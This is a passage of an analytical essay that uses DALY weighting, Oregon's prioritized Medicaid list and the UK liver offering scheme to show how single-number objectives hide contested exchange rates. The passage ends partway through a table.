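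People seem to find the second kind of question much harder. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* asked a representative panel of Dutch adults which of two people was healthier, and got consistent answers when it asked again. But it took the link to death from the global study, because earlier web surveys had produced poor data on it. The Dutch weights therefore reflect Dutch opinion on whether asthma is worse than diabetes, but not on how either compares with dying, which is the comparison that fixes *w*.

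The surveys found surprising agreement. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, a report from the 2015 edition, found no systematic differences in the weights by education, income or country. It added that the global comparisons would still use a worldwide average even if later surveys found such differences. This agreement might suggest that people share more of an exchange rate than the argument about optimizers assumes.

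But they may agree because the question is so narrow. Respondents judge who is healthier, whereas the original study defined the burden of disease as a loss of well-being. A blind person may be in excellent health and still struggle to find work, especially in a poor country. Turner and colleagues report that critics consider the current weight for blindness too low for this reason, and that some attribute the agreement between countries to the narrow definition. It is sensible for a survey to use a question that people answer alike, but most people want less disease because illness makes life worse, and the weights no longer measure how much worse.

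### Ten infants or fourteen adults

The original study also weighted each year of life by the person's age and by how far in the future the year comes. The weight for a year at age *x* was 0.1658*x* × e^(−0.04*x*), which is about 0.68 at age 5, 1.52 at 25 and 0.62 at 75. Giving What We Can's *What values do we need keep in mind about DALY part I* attributes the age weights to the social roles that people play at different ages, while the Slovenian study of encephalitis gives productivity as the main rationale. These reasons are quite different, since a parent of small children who earns nothing has an important social role without being economically productive.

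Future years also lost value at 3% a year, so a healthy year ten years from now counted for about 26% less than a healthy year today. Suppose a health service can save either ten infants, who each have 80 years ahead of them, or fourteen adults of 30, who each have 50. Without adjustments, the infants gain 800 years and the adults 700. With continuous discounting at a rate *r*, a person who gains *L* years gains a discounted total of

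(1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r*.

At 3%, that comes to 30.3 years for each infant and 25.9 for each adult. The ten infants total 303 years and the fourteen adults 363, so the ranking reverses. An infant's advantage over an adult is the last 30 years of life, which come so late that each counts for less than a quarter of a present year.

| Adjustments | Ten infants | Fourteen adults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 700 |
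| Age weights only | 859 | 713 |
| 3% discount only | 303 | 363 |
| Both | 330 | 414 |

With age weights alone, the infants still rank first, because an infant who survives will also live through the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. The discount rate decides which group ranks first, and the two tie at a rate of almost exactly 1%. Turner and colleagues report that national guidelines for evaluating health programmes generally recommend discounting health at between 1.5% and 5%, which would put the adults first. Someone who sees no reason to care less about a child's seventieth year than about her tenth would save the infants. Both rankings are admissible because the goal is to reduce disease, and it doesn't specify when.

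Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the consequences of both discounting and age weighting unacceptable. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3% discount but left out the age weights, arguing that children and older people should not count for less than adults. The original Global Burden of Disease study had published results with and without each adjustment, so readers could choose. The 2010 edition dropped both. *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years* explains the change as an attempt to simplify and says that the underlying questions have no single correct answer.

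Dropping the discount and the age weights simplified the arithmetic, but it was still a choice to use a discount rate of zero and to count every age equally. Many people would defend both positions, though the fourteen adults might not.

Studies of what to fund also still use discounting. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that they report two sets of results, one that discounts only costs, at 3%, and one that discounts both costs and health at 3%. According to Turner and colleagues, the WHO wanted to avoid taking a side. An official can compare the two sets and consider why they differ, but an optimizer choosing between the infants and the adults needs a rule for which set to follow or how to combine them, and choosing any such rule means taking a side.

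The results that discount only costs would cause more trouble. Suppose a vaccination campaign costs £1 million and averts 1,000 DALYs whenever it takes place. If we discount future costs by 3% a year but don't discount future health, a delay of 24 years halves the cost per DALY averted, and a delay of 48 years cuts it to a quarter. Economists call this the Keeler-Cretin paradox, and some think it has little practical importance. They are probably right about health ministries, since no minister would put off vaccination forever to improve a ratio. But a system that literally minimized discounted cost per DALY averted, and could choose the date, would never vaccinate anyone. People can use a slightly inconsistent method for years because they don't follow it to conclusions like this one.

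### What counts as disease, and how far anyone may go to prevent it

The Global Burden of Disease assigns a disability weight to deafness. *Disability Weights for Chronic Mercury Intoxication Resulting from Gold Mining Activities* used that weight as a fixed point when estimating how bad mercury poisoning is. But many Deaf people who sign regard themselves as members of a linguistic minority and don't think they need a cure. The Global Burden of Disease also has weights for autism, and some autistic people object for similar reasons. An optimizer that counts DALYs would treat a fall in the number of deaf or autistic children as progress. Lowering the weights wouldn't satisfy those who object, because any weight above zero still makes fewer such children an improvement. But a weight of zero for deafness would count no loss for a person who loses their hearing at 50 and hates it.

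Ageing is a harder case. The WHO planned to replace the term "senility" with "old age" in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. Some researchers welcomed this as a sign that medicine might come to treat ageing as something to cure. Many geriatricians and advocates for older people objected, partly because doctors who could record "old age" might stop looking for a treatable illness. The WHO changed the term to "ageing-associated decline in intrinsic capacity" before the revision took effect in January 2022.

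Ageing never appears in the burden study's results as a cause of death, because the study attributes every death to a specific cause. When the recorded cause is too vague to use, statisticians reassign the death, as von der Lippe and colleagues describe. In Australia, the global study's method picked out 18% of deaths for reassignment and the national method only about 10%. The results still include the effects of ageing, because life expectancy is above zero at every age and a death at 95 therefore counts as some years of life lost. A drug that slowed ageing would avert an enormous number of DALYs from heart disease, cancer and dementia. An optimizer that searched widely enough to find such a drug would rank it near the top, even though ageing isn't classified as a cause. If the count stopped at 75, the same drug would get no credit for preventing later deaths. The seemingly technical choice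 of life table therefore settles much of the dispute over the word "disease".

The formula also has no term for how a programme achieves its results. A city might stop an outbreak by persuading people to accept a vaccine, by vaccinating them without their consent, or by locking them in their homes for a month. If all three averted the same number of DALYs, they would score the same. Confinement would worsen the third one's score only if it made people ill, because the weights since 2010 measure only health. People who want less disease disagree about when a quarantine is justified, and minimizing DALYs doesn't resolve that disagreement. They would also have to agree on rules about which methods are allowed.

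Births show most clearly why such constraints are necessary. Everyone who is born will at some point be ill and eventually die, and both add to the total, so the surest way to minimize it is for nobody to have children. A total of healthy years lived has the opposite defect, since it rises with every birth. Dividing by the population doesn't solve the problem, because preventing only the births of people likely to be disabled would lower the average too. That was roughly the purpose of the forced sterilization that the Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell*. No health economist recommends any of this. Analysts usually compare programmes for a given population and leave out the number of births, so they have rarely had to write down a constraint against preventing births, but anyone who uses an optimizer to minimize the total has to include one.

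### Accepting the number without accepting the reasons

Despite these disputes, health officials and charities around the world use the DALY, and the OpenAI Foundation mentioned it in a job advertisement. This wide use is the best evidence for the reply that people can agree on a number, such as a speed limit, without agreeing on why it is right.

Sunstein defended something similar in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1999). Cost-benefit analysis compares a regulation's benefits with its costs, usually in money, even when the benefits are lives saved. Economists tend to justify it by efficiency, measuring value by what people are willing to pay. Many people reject that theory because the rich can pay more. Sunstein argued that they can still accept the practice because it corrects errors of judgement that nobody wants to make, such as overreacting to vivid dangers and overlooking the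 side effects of measures against them. Supporters can therefore have an incompletely theorized agreement on the method itself.

The DALY seems to fit this description. People who thought that age weights reflected productivity and people who thought that they reflected social roles could use the same curve. A charity that wants to direct money to neglected diseases and a finance ministry that wants a healthier workforce can consult the same estimates. The DALY is still in use nearly thirty years after Anand and Hanson published their critique in 1997. If the argument about optimizers implied that people must settle their deeper disagreements before they can agree on an exchange rate, the DALY would be a good counterexample.

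However, little has lasted besides the unit and the institutions that maintain it. The parameters changed so much that minimizing DALYs would mean saving the fourteen adults under the 1996 version, with its discount, but the ten infants under the 2010 version. Users have changed the DALY too. Thailand removed the age weights, and the Netherlands estimated its own disability weights. Turner and colleagues find that some analysts still use outdated weights, or weights that the study never adopted. Critics may more easily accept a number that they can adjust for their own purposes and that others will revise in a few years. But an optimizer's choices follow from a single set of parameters until someone changes it.

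A developer who copies the burden study's use of a single number could also copy its practice of revising how that number is calculated. If the parties agreed in advance on who may change the weights, how often, and after consulting whom, a fair procedure would justify the particular *w* chosen, and step 4 of the argument would be much weaker. The burden study is only a partial model for this, because although its surveys gave the public a say in the disability weights, a small group of researchers decided what to ask, and nobody held a vote on whether to drop the discount.

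What the number decides also matters. A speed limit that is slightly too low delays each driver by a few minutes and applies to everyone on the road. An estimate of disease burden does most people no direct harm, because officials who read it also consider what is feasible, affordable and fair. The exact weights also matter little for the OpenAI Foundation's threshold. Tuberculosis, one of its examples, kills so many people that it would qualify under any plausible weights. People with different values of *w* have little reason to quarrel while the number only helps to list large problems.

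Anand and Hanson thought that measuring a burden and allocating resources were separate tasks that required different information, and they criticized the DALY's proponents for treating them as one. They showed that allocating resources to minimize total DALYs is inequitable. Suppose two patients need the same operation to survive, and each would then live another 40 years. One is otherwise healthy, so saving her averts 40 DALYs. The other has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.3. If he lives, he will add 0.3 DALYs to the total every year, so saving him averts only 28. If only one operating theatre is available, minimizing DALYs means saving the patient without the disability.

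The researchers who set the weights say that the weights measure health and do not judge the worth of persons. That is a fair description of the surveys, in which thousands of people said which of two strangers was healthier. Nobody asked them which stranger a surgeon should save. The disabled patient could accept 0.3 as a measure of how much his condition reduces his health and still deny that it should affect his place in the queue. If the number decides who is treated, he has a strong reason to ask where it came from, and so to raise the questions that the surveys avoided. Acceptance of the DALY as a statistic is therefore weak evidence that people would accept it as a rule for rationing care. Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments came much closer to testing that.

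## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments

Oregon used a measure much like the DALY to decide which treatments the public would pay for. The effort began after the death of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia who needed a bone marrow transplant in 1987. His family relied on Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes, but Oregon's legislature had stopped paying for most transplants earlier that year. It funded prenatal care for more than 1,200 pregnant women instead, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Oregon's New Medical Plan Seeks to Ration Treatment*. Coby's family tried to raise $100,000 themselves, but he died that December.

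John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician, was then president of the state senate. According to *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997), Kitzhaber saw three ways to control the cost of Medicaid: cover fewer people, pay doctors less, or cover fewer treatments. He preferred the third, as long as the state gave up the least useful treatments first. At the time, only 57% of Oregonians below the federal poverty line qualified for Medicaid. A 1989 law promised to cover the rest as well. To pay for this, a commission would rank every treatment, and the legislature would draw a line across the list where the money ran out.

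The law required a ranking "from the most important to the least important", according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), but let the commission decide what "important" meant. Legislators could vote for it whether they thought transplants or prenatal care mattered most, so the law was an incompletely specified agreement.

The commission had eleven members: five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker, and four people who represented patients and purchasers. According to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, it consulted the public through twelve hearings, about fifty community meetings and a survey of 1,001 residents. Two thirds of the people at the community meetings worked in health care, and only 5% were on Medicaid.

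### The formula of 1990

For its first draft, the commission gave each treatment a number:

cost per QALY = cost of treatment / (expected gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts).

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year in full health. Quality of life runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and the commission took its values from the survey. For example, a year with chronic pain or stiffness counted as 0.747. Analysts found the expected gain by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results separately with and without treatment, and taking the difference. Baker (1999) reports in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* that removing an inflamed appendix cost $122 per QALY.

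The commission put the treatments with the lowest cost per QALY at the top of the list. Hadorn's *Oregon priority setting process* explains that, in standard theory, funding treatments in this order until the money runs out buys the largest expected health benefit the budget allows. The commission had therefore designed an optimization procedure, although people would carry it out.

The draft appeared in May 1990, and people hated it. Baron and Ubel (2001) recount in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that it ranked tooth caps at about the same level as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the woman. Straightening teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above some treatments for very serious illnesses. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*,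 mention the possibility that the state would cover tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis.

Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| | Tooth cap | Emergency operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 | $4,800 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.1 | 1 |
| Years the gain lasts | 4 | 40 |
| QALYs gained | 0.4 | 40 |
| Cost per QALY | $100 | $120 |

The operation does 100 times as much good as the cap, but it costs 120 times as much, so the cap ranks higher. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 120 teeth and gain 48 QALYs instead of 40. The physician David Eddy, whose analysis Baker summarizes, calculated that the real price of one operation for ectopic pregnancy would cover 105 tooth caps.

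The formula therefore contained an exchange rate between tooth caps and lives, 100 caps to one life in the invented example. Nobody had proposed that rate. It followed from survey answers about discomfort, estimates of how long a cap lasts, and multiplication. People noticed it only when they saw the two treatments side by side.

The order of two treatments matters to patients only if the funding line falls between them. The commission withdrew the 1990 draft before the legislature could draw a line, so nobody was denied an appendectomy because of it. But people had reason to object early, since a later budget cut could have put the line between appendectomy and a treatment ranked above it.

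### Was the method wrong, or the data?

Hadorn, who advised the commission, blamed the method. As Baron and Ubel summarize his view, better data would not have fixed the draft, because ranking by cost-effectiveness conflicts with the *rule of rescue*. This is the widespread conviction that someone whose life is in danger should come first, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

Eddy thought much of the trouble was technical. He said the commission had lumped different patients together and misestimated outcomes and how long they lasted. He also blamed errors in the cost data, according to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter responding to him. He defended the draft against critics who had ignored costs, and argued that people would not need the analysis if they already knew the right order. But he agreed that something was missing. People are glad when a stranger's life is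 saved, and he proposed adding this "vicarious utility" to the value of the treatment.

His proposal gives rescue extra weight in the objective, but other treatments can still outrank it. Suppose that saving a life is worth an extra 10 QALYs to everyone else. The operation in the table now gains 50 QALYs at $96 each and moves ahead of the cap. If dentists then find a way to cap a tooth for $38, the cap costs $95 per QALY and takes the lead again. A strict rule of rescue would put the operation first regardless of the total benefit or the price of a cap. But applied without exception, the rule would require spending any sum on a tiny chance of saving one person before spending anything on teeth, and few people would accept that either.

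Baron and Ubel suspected that the objections came partly from the way people read lists. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments while taking cost into account, ranked the treatments by each person's own ratings, and asked whether anything was in the wrong place. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move expensive, highly beneficial treatments up, as though they had stopped thinking about cost. The tendency was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1, but it means an objection to a ranking isn't always a considered judgement about what matters.

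People also seem to overrate the severity of minor ailments. Baron and Ubel describe a survey about a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts about once a month, until the patient takes an aspirin. The average rating was 92 on a scale from 0 for death to 100 for perfect health. By that rating, curing about a dozen such cysts would be worth as much as saving a life for the same length of time. Such small errors can change a ranking. If the cap in the table improved quality of life by 0.08 instead of 0.1, it would cost $125 per QALY and fall behind the operation.

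The best evidence about the data comes from *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996), which used rank correlations, where 1 means two orderings match and about 0 means they are unrelated. The 1990 list followed Oregon's own cost-effectiveness figures almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, but had essentially no relation to estimates in the published literature, with a correlation of −0.08. Part of the mismatch may arise because Oregon did not discount future health or subtract later savings on care, but these differences in method seem unlikely to explain a correlation near zero.

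The 1990 draft is weaker evidence for the argument about optimizers than it first appears because, according to DiPrete and Coffman, the ranking conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, physician or not. If optimizing had favored one side of a hidden disagreement, at least one commissioner should have been pleased with the result. Perhaps none of them would have accepted it, as one would expect if the data were bad or the objective left out something they all cared about.

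But better data would not have ended the dispute over rescue. The invented example contains no errors, and treating the tooth still ranks first. Any formula that adds up benefits and divides by cost will rank some minor treatment above some lifesaving one if the minor treatment is cheap enough.

### Seventeen categories and a lot of moving by hand

The commission concluded that its formula could estimate the cost of fixing a problem but not the importance of fixing it. For the 1991 list, it first sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, and maternity care came second. Treatments that prevent death without full recovery were third, comfort care for the dying was seventh, and infertility treatment was fifteenth. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by expected benefit, no longer dividing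 by cost. Finally, the commissioners went through the list line by line and moved any treatment that seemed out of place.

The finished list had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature funded the first 587. Surgery for a slipped disc ranked 588th and was not funded. Treatment for the common cold, attempts to cure terminal cancer and life support for the most premature babies also ranked too low. The Los Angeles Times reported that state senators declined to apply the same cut-off to their own health insurance.

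*Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) includes a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. The agency found that the line-by-line review had moved 53% of the treatments at least 25 places and 24% at least 100, whereas the commission's staff believed it had moved only about a quarter of them. Thirty treatments rose above the funding line and thirty fell below it. The category ranking and the commissioners' adjustments determined most of the order, and the survey and outcome data had surprisingly little effect.

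The commissioners' judgement improved the list, even by the standard of cost-effectiveness. Tengs and colleagues found that the 1991 list had a correlation of 0.39 with published cost-effectiveness estimates, although its correlation with Oregon's own figures had dropped to 0.06. The commissioners had largely ignored those figures, yet their list matched the published estimates better than the formula's list had. A correlation of 0.39 is still modest, so they were plainly following other considerations too.

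Eleven people could repair the list because it was short enough to read and they knew what the entries meant. They could see that a dental treatment was ranked in the wrong place without a theory of why. Sunstein prefers this kind of agreement, on particular cases, to agreement on abstractions. But the repairs took many unpaid meetings over three years, and the staff still misjudged how much of the list the group had changed. If an optimizer searched a million options, reviewers would have little chance of finding the strange ones unless something else picked them out first.

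### The disability law

Oregon needed federal permission to use the list for Medicaid. On 3 August 1992, the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. His department concluded that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, and that this premise was inconsistent with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

The list ranked treatments rather than patients, but an operation that saves a patient and leaves her disabled gains fewer QALYs than one that restores her to full health. It therefore tends to rank lower, even though both patients would die without surgery. The size of the difference depended on the telephone survey, and people without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than people who have it do. Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect, but its own analysis showed that replacing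 every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one of them 161 places.

The department also objected that the commissioners had used "quality of life" and "ability to function" as reasons for moving treatments by hand. Its other objection was to the ranking of liver transplants for cirrhosis, which the commissioners had placed at line 690 for alcoholic cirrhosis and line 366 for other cirrhosis. The department treated alcoholism as a disability and saw no medical reason for the gap. It suggested that Oregon could instead require evidence that an alcoholic patient had enough support to stay in rehabilitation.

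This disagreement fits the argument about optimizers much better than the quarrel over tooth caps does. People who want a healthier population can disagree about whether a year in a wheelchair should count for less than a year without one. Oregon settled that question with survey averages, and disabled people who disagreed objected. The law then acted as a side constraint, because Oregon could not defend the ranking by showing that it produced more health.

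Nearly everyone agreed with the constraint against discriminating against disabled people, but they had not fully specified what counted as discrimination. The commissioners did not think that they had discriminated. Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal somewhat questionable, and reports that some Oregonians suspected President George H. W. Bush of not wanting to look like a "rationing president" in an election year. Robert Kaplan, who had developed the quality-of-life measure for Oregon, thought that removing it would harm disabled people. A treatment that gives a paralysed woman back the use of her hands but not her legs neither saves her life nor cures her disability, so most of its benefit is not counted without a measure of quality of life.

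The commission gave in and removed the survey data. It ranked treatments mainly by how much they improved five-year survival, and again used its judgement to adjust the results. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993. According to Bodenheimer, 85% of the treatments still had almost the same rank as before. The survey may never have mattered much, but DiPrete and Coffman say that many of the values the public had expressed, including those from the telephone survey, re-entered the list through the commissioners' judgement, even though the survey data were no longer part of the calculation.

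### From 1994 to the end of the list

The plan started in February 1994, added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid in its first three years, and became popular. By 1997, complaints about the list were rare because of other features of the plan, not because people had finally agreed on an exchange rate.

The line stayed low on the list, where most of the excluded treatments did little good, and the legislature could not move it without federal approval. In 1997, it tried to raise the cut-off from line 581 to line 574, but the federal government allowed only 578. DiPrete and Coffman warn that the range just above line 530 contains serious, treatable illnesses. Health plans that received a fixed payment per person covered 87% of patients, and these plans could choose to pay for treatments below the line. One plan approved a $75,000 course of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old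 with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and below the line. A committee had used its discretion to bring back the rule of rescue. Because of this leniency, the list saved only about 2%, according to research cited in The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*.

Since 2008, Oregon has ranked treatments by a new formula, which the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) sets out:

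score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for treatment.

The list has nine categories, weighted from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care that makes little difference. Total impact combines scores for healthy life, suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of those affected, plus prevention of complications in some categories. Cost only breaks ties. Treating schizophrenia scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600, while treating a mild sprain scores 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2. The commissioners had to adjust fewer than 5% of the results by hand, compared with more than 70% under the previous method. They had probably used their judgement in setting the category weights instead.

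Those weights are exchange rates too. Prevention has a weight of 95, while curing a fatal condition such as appendicitis has a weight of 40. If two treatments are equally effective and equally needed, a preventive service with an impact of 7 outranks a lifesaving one with an impact of 15. This is less alarming than the tooth caps because both services would be far above the funding line. DiPrete and Coffman expected the new method to change the order considerably but leave almost the same treatments unfunded.

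Disability advocates kept objecting to QALYs, which could still appear in the research the commission consulted. In 2024, the Oregon Legislature passed Senate Bill 1508, which forbids the commission, with limited exceptions, to rely on general quality-of-life measures when judging a treatment's value. The House passed it 53 to 1, the governor signed it on 20 March, and it took effect on 1 January 2025 (LegiPlex, 2024). Disability Rights Oregon's *Big Wins from the Short 2024 Legislative Session* (2024) calls Oregon the first state to ban the QALY.

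Supporters backed the bill for different reasons. Disability groups objected to a measure that gives less value to a year of a disabled person's life. The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory* found that the insulin manufacturer Eli Lilly and a national patients' group with ties to drug companies also supported the bill, which capped what insured patients pay for insulin. Drug companies have a financial interest in the QALY ban because states use such measures to bargain over prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a similar ban across all state Medicaid programmes would cost the federal government $505 million through 2033. So the ban was probably also an incompletely theorized agreement, this time on a side constraint.

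Oregon will soon stop using its ranked list to decide who gets treatment. The federal government confirmed in January 2026 that the state must stop refusing coverage because of a treatment's position on the list, according to the Oregon Health Authority (2026), and the state's permission to refuse on that basis ends by 1 January 2027. The Oregon Health Authority's *BUP Fact Sheet* explains that Oregon will then cover every "medically necessary" service in the categories that federal law makes mandatory. Someone will have to interpret that phrase, which Eddy once called "hopelessly vague", for each patient.

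## The algorithm that allocates donor livers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom uses a formula to rank individual patients when someone donates a liver, whereas Oregon ranked treatments. About 700 people in the United Kingdom are waiting for a liver at any time, and 69 died waiting in one recent year, according to agediscrimination.info.

Until March 2018, each donor hospital belonged to the zone of one transplant centre, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes. That centre got the first offer of a liver donated there and chose which of its patients to treat. If it declined the liver, other centres could choose one of their patients. Doctors chose largely by need, which they estimated with a score called UKELD. It uses a few blood tests to predict how long someone will survive on the waiting list.

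Martine Walmsley of PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, recalls that people generally agreed this system had to change. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe three aims for its replacement, the National Liver Offering Scheme, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The scheme was meant to make offers more transparent, keep the people on the waiting list alive for as long as possible overall, and give them fairer access to transplants. Hardly anyone would object to these aims. But they leave open how to compare a young patient's years of life with an old patient's, and what to do when fairness and survival conflict, so the agreement behind the scheme was incompletely specified.

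### How the score works

For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient with a suitable blood group and weight. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from the public body that runs the scheme, defines it as

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

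The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that patient's doctors decline, the offer passes to the next.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant. Both start from the survival curve of a typical past patient, then raise or lower the risk of death according to characteristics such as age or kidney function. The first version used data from patients who joined the list or received a liver between 2006 and 2012.

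The algorithm is a modest optimizer, but it optimizes harder than the old system did because it searches a national list instead of one centre's patients. It also controls fewer livers than its critics sometimes imply. The most urgent patients are offered livers first, without using the score. When a donor's heart has stopped before donation, the liver still goes to a centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts about 6,600 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, of which roughly 2,400 used livers that centres had accepted for patients selected using the score.

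Some patients have a "variant syndrome", such as itching so severe that they can't sleep or work, which may ruin their lives but is unlikely to kill them soon. The score can't be used to compare their need with that of other patients, so a random draw sends them about a tenth of the livers that reach this stage. They make up about a tenth of new adult registrations. The designers therefore didn't have to decide how much survival a year of unbearable itching is worth, but they did have to choose what share of the livers these patients would get.

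### Five years as an exchange rate between ages

Suppose a 30-year-old woman expects to live 4.7 of the next five years with a transplant and 4.0 without one. A 62-year-old man expects to live 4.2 years with it and 1.5 without it. His score is 2.7 and hers is 0.7, so he gets the offer.

The score gives full weight to every year up to the fifth and none to the sixth or any later year. To see how much this matters, suppose that each person's risk of death stays constant at the level that produces these figures. If the yearly death rate is *h*, the expected number of years lived within the next *T* years is

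(1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*.

The woman's rate is then about 0.025 with a transplant and 0.093 without, and the man's is about 0.072 with and 0.64 without.

| Years counted | Woman's gain | Man's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Whole lifetime | 29.2 | 12.3 |

Over a lifetime, she gains more than twice as much as he does, but she overtakes him only at a horizon of about 29 years, so even quadrupling the current horizon would not help her. Real risks rise with age, and his would rise sooner, so she would probably overtake him earlier than that.

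The lifetime figures also assume that she never gets another chance. She can probably wait for another liver and he probably can't, so if he takes this one and she takes one next year, both may live for a long time. This is a strong argument for his priority, but it fails if somebody more urgent outranks her every time. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues discuss the newspaper's investigation in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue.

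The designers chose a five-year limit because they had no data beyond five years, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Nobody seems to have argued that a patient's later years are worthless. As with Oregon's tooth caps, a practical decision about something else set an exchange rate. But in this case a patient group warned officials, in 2015, that the limit would understate what younger patients gain, and that these patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives.

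### Fewer deaths, and a longer wait for the young

Before the scheme began, Allen and colleagues simulated allocating livers to past patients whose records had not been used to build the models. They compared allocation by predicted survival on the list, by predicted survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. Using the difference reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life, as *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* also reports. Because one approach did well on both measures, nobody had to decide how many years of life were worth one death.

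Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer after joining it, while survival after transplants got no worse. They compared time periods instead of running a controlled trial, and the scheme had introduced national sharing and the score together. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from sharing livers nationally, or simply from measuring need better.

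The longer record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults joining the list for a planned transplant died or became too ill for one within a year. Since the scheme began, the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to the ninety-month review. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the higher figures don't show that the score stopped working.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) examined how age affects the score. The researchers used records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The researchers combined the records with representative synthetic data, calculated the score, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those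 aged 60 or over.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score, in days | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill according to UKELD and the scores used in the United States and much of continental Europe, which do not give priority by age. But the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could probably get an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

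Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for both groups, because most recipients of any age live for most of the first five years. So a score meant to combine need with benefit mostly measures need, as Narayanan and colleagues also point out. Measuring survival over a longer period would give more weight to the benefit to younger patients.

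Attia and colleagues modelled what the score predicts, so their table cannot show whether the predictions are right. They also acknowledge that, although livers had moved from younger to older patients, mortality had become more equal across ages and short-term deaths on the list had fallen. A count in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a companion paper to the 2021 methods, suggests that older patients were still at considerable risk. During the scheme's first full financial year, 7% of listed patients in their sixties died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with about 3% of those aged 17 to 49.

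Under the old system, patients aged 26 to 39 already waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to agediscrimination.info. After the scheme began, the gap between younger patients and those over 60 grew to 156 days.

### The mistake about cancer

The score was wrong in a different way about patients with liver cancer. It predicted that they would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise similar patients without cancer, so they rarely received offers of livers in its first three years. Attia, Rowe and colleagues described the problem in a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

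The data made such errors likely. Cancer and non-cancer patients had separate models, and the first cancer model used data from only 660 people. Few patients were still waiting after two years, because most had received a liver, died or left the list, but the model had to predict survival over five years. The sickest patients had also tended to get livers first, so the records seldom showed how soon they would have died without one. The statisticians adjusted for this, but the adjustment made their estimates much more uncertain.

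Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter that July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed that the score had reduced deaths. The same comment cites another reply, in which Qu and Schmelzle warned that the American score the critics favoured has its own problems with cancer patients. These are reasons to be cautious about giving cancer patients more livers, but they don't explain why having cancer should make someone likely to live longer without a transplant.

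The scheme's monitors had noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients by 2019, and a working group began to revise the score. It tested 14 versions on the same 1,194 patients and 559 donors from 2018–19. Five of the results, counting cancer patients by how often they came first in line, were:

| | Died or became too ill | Share to cancer patients | Total years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
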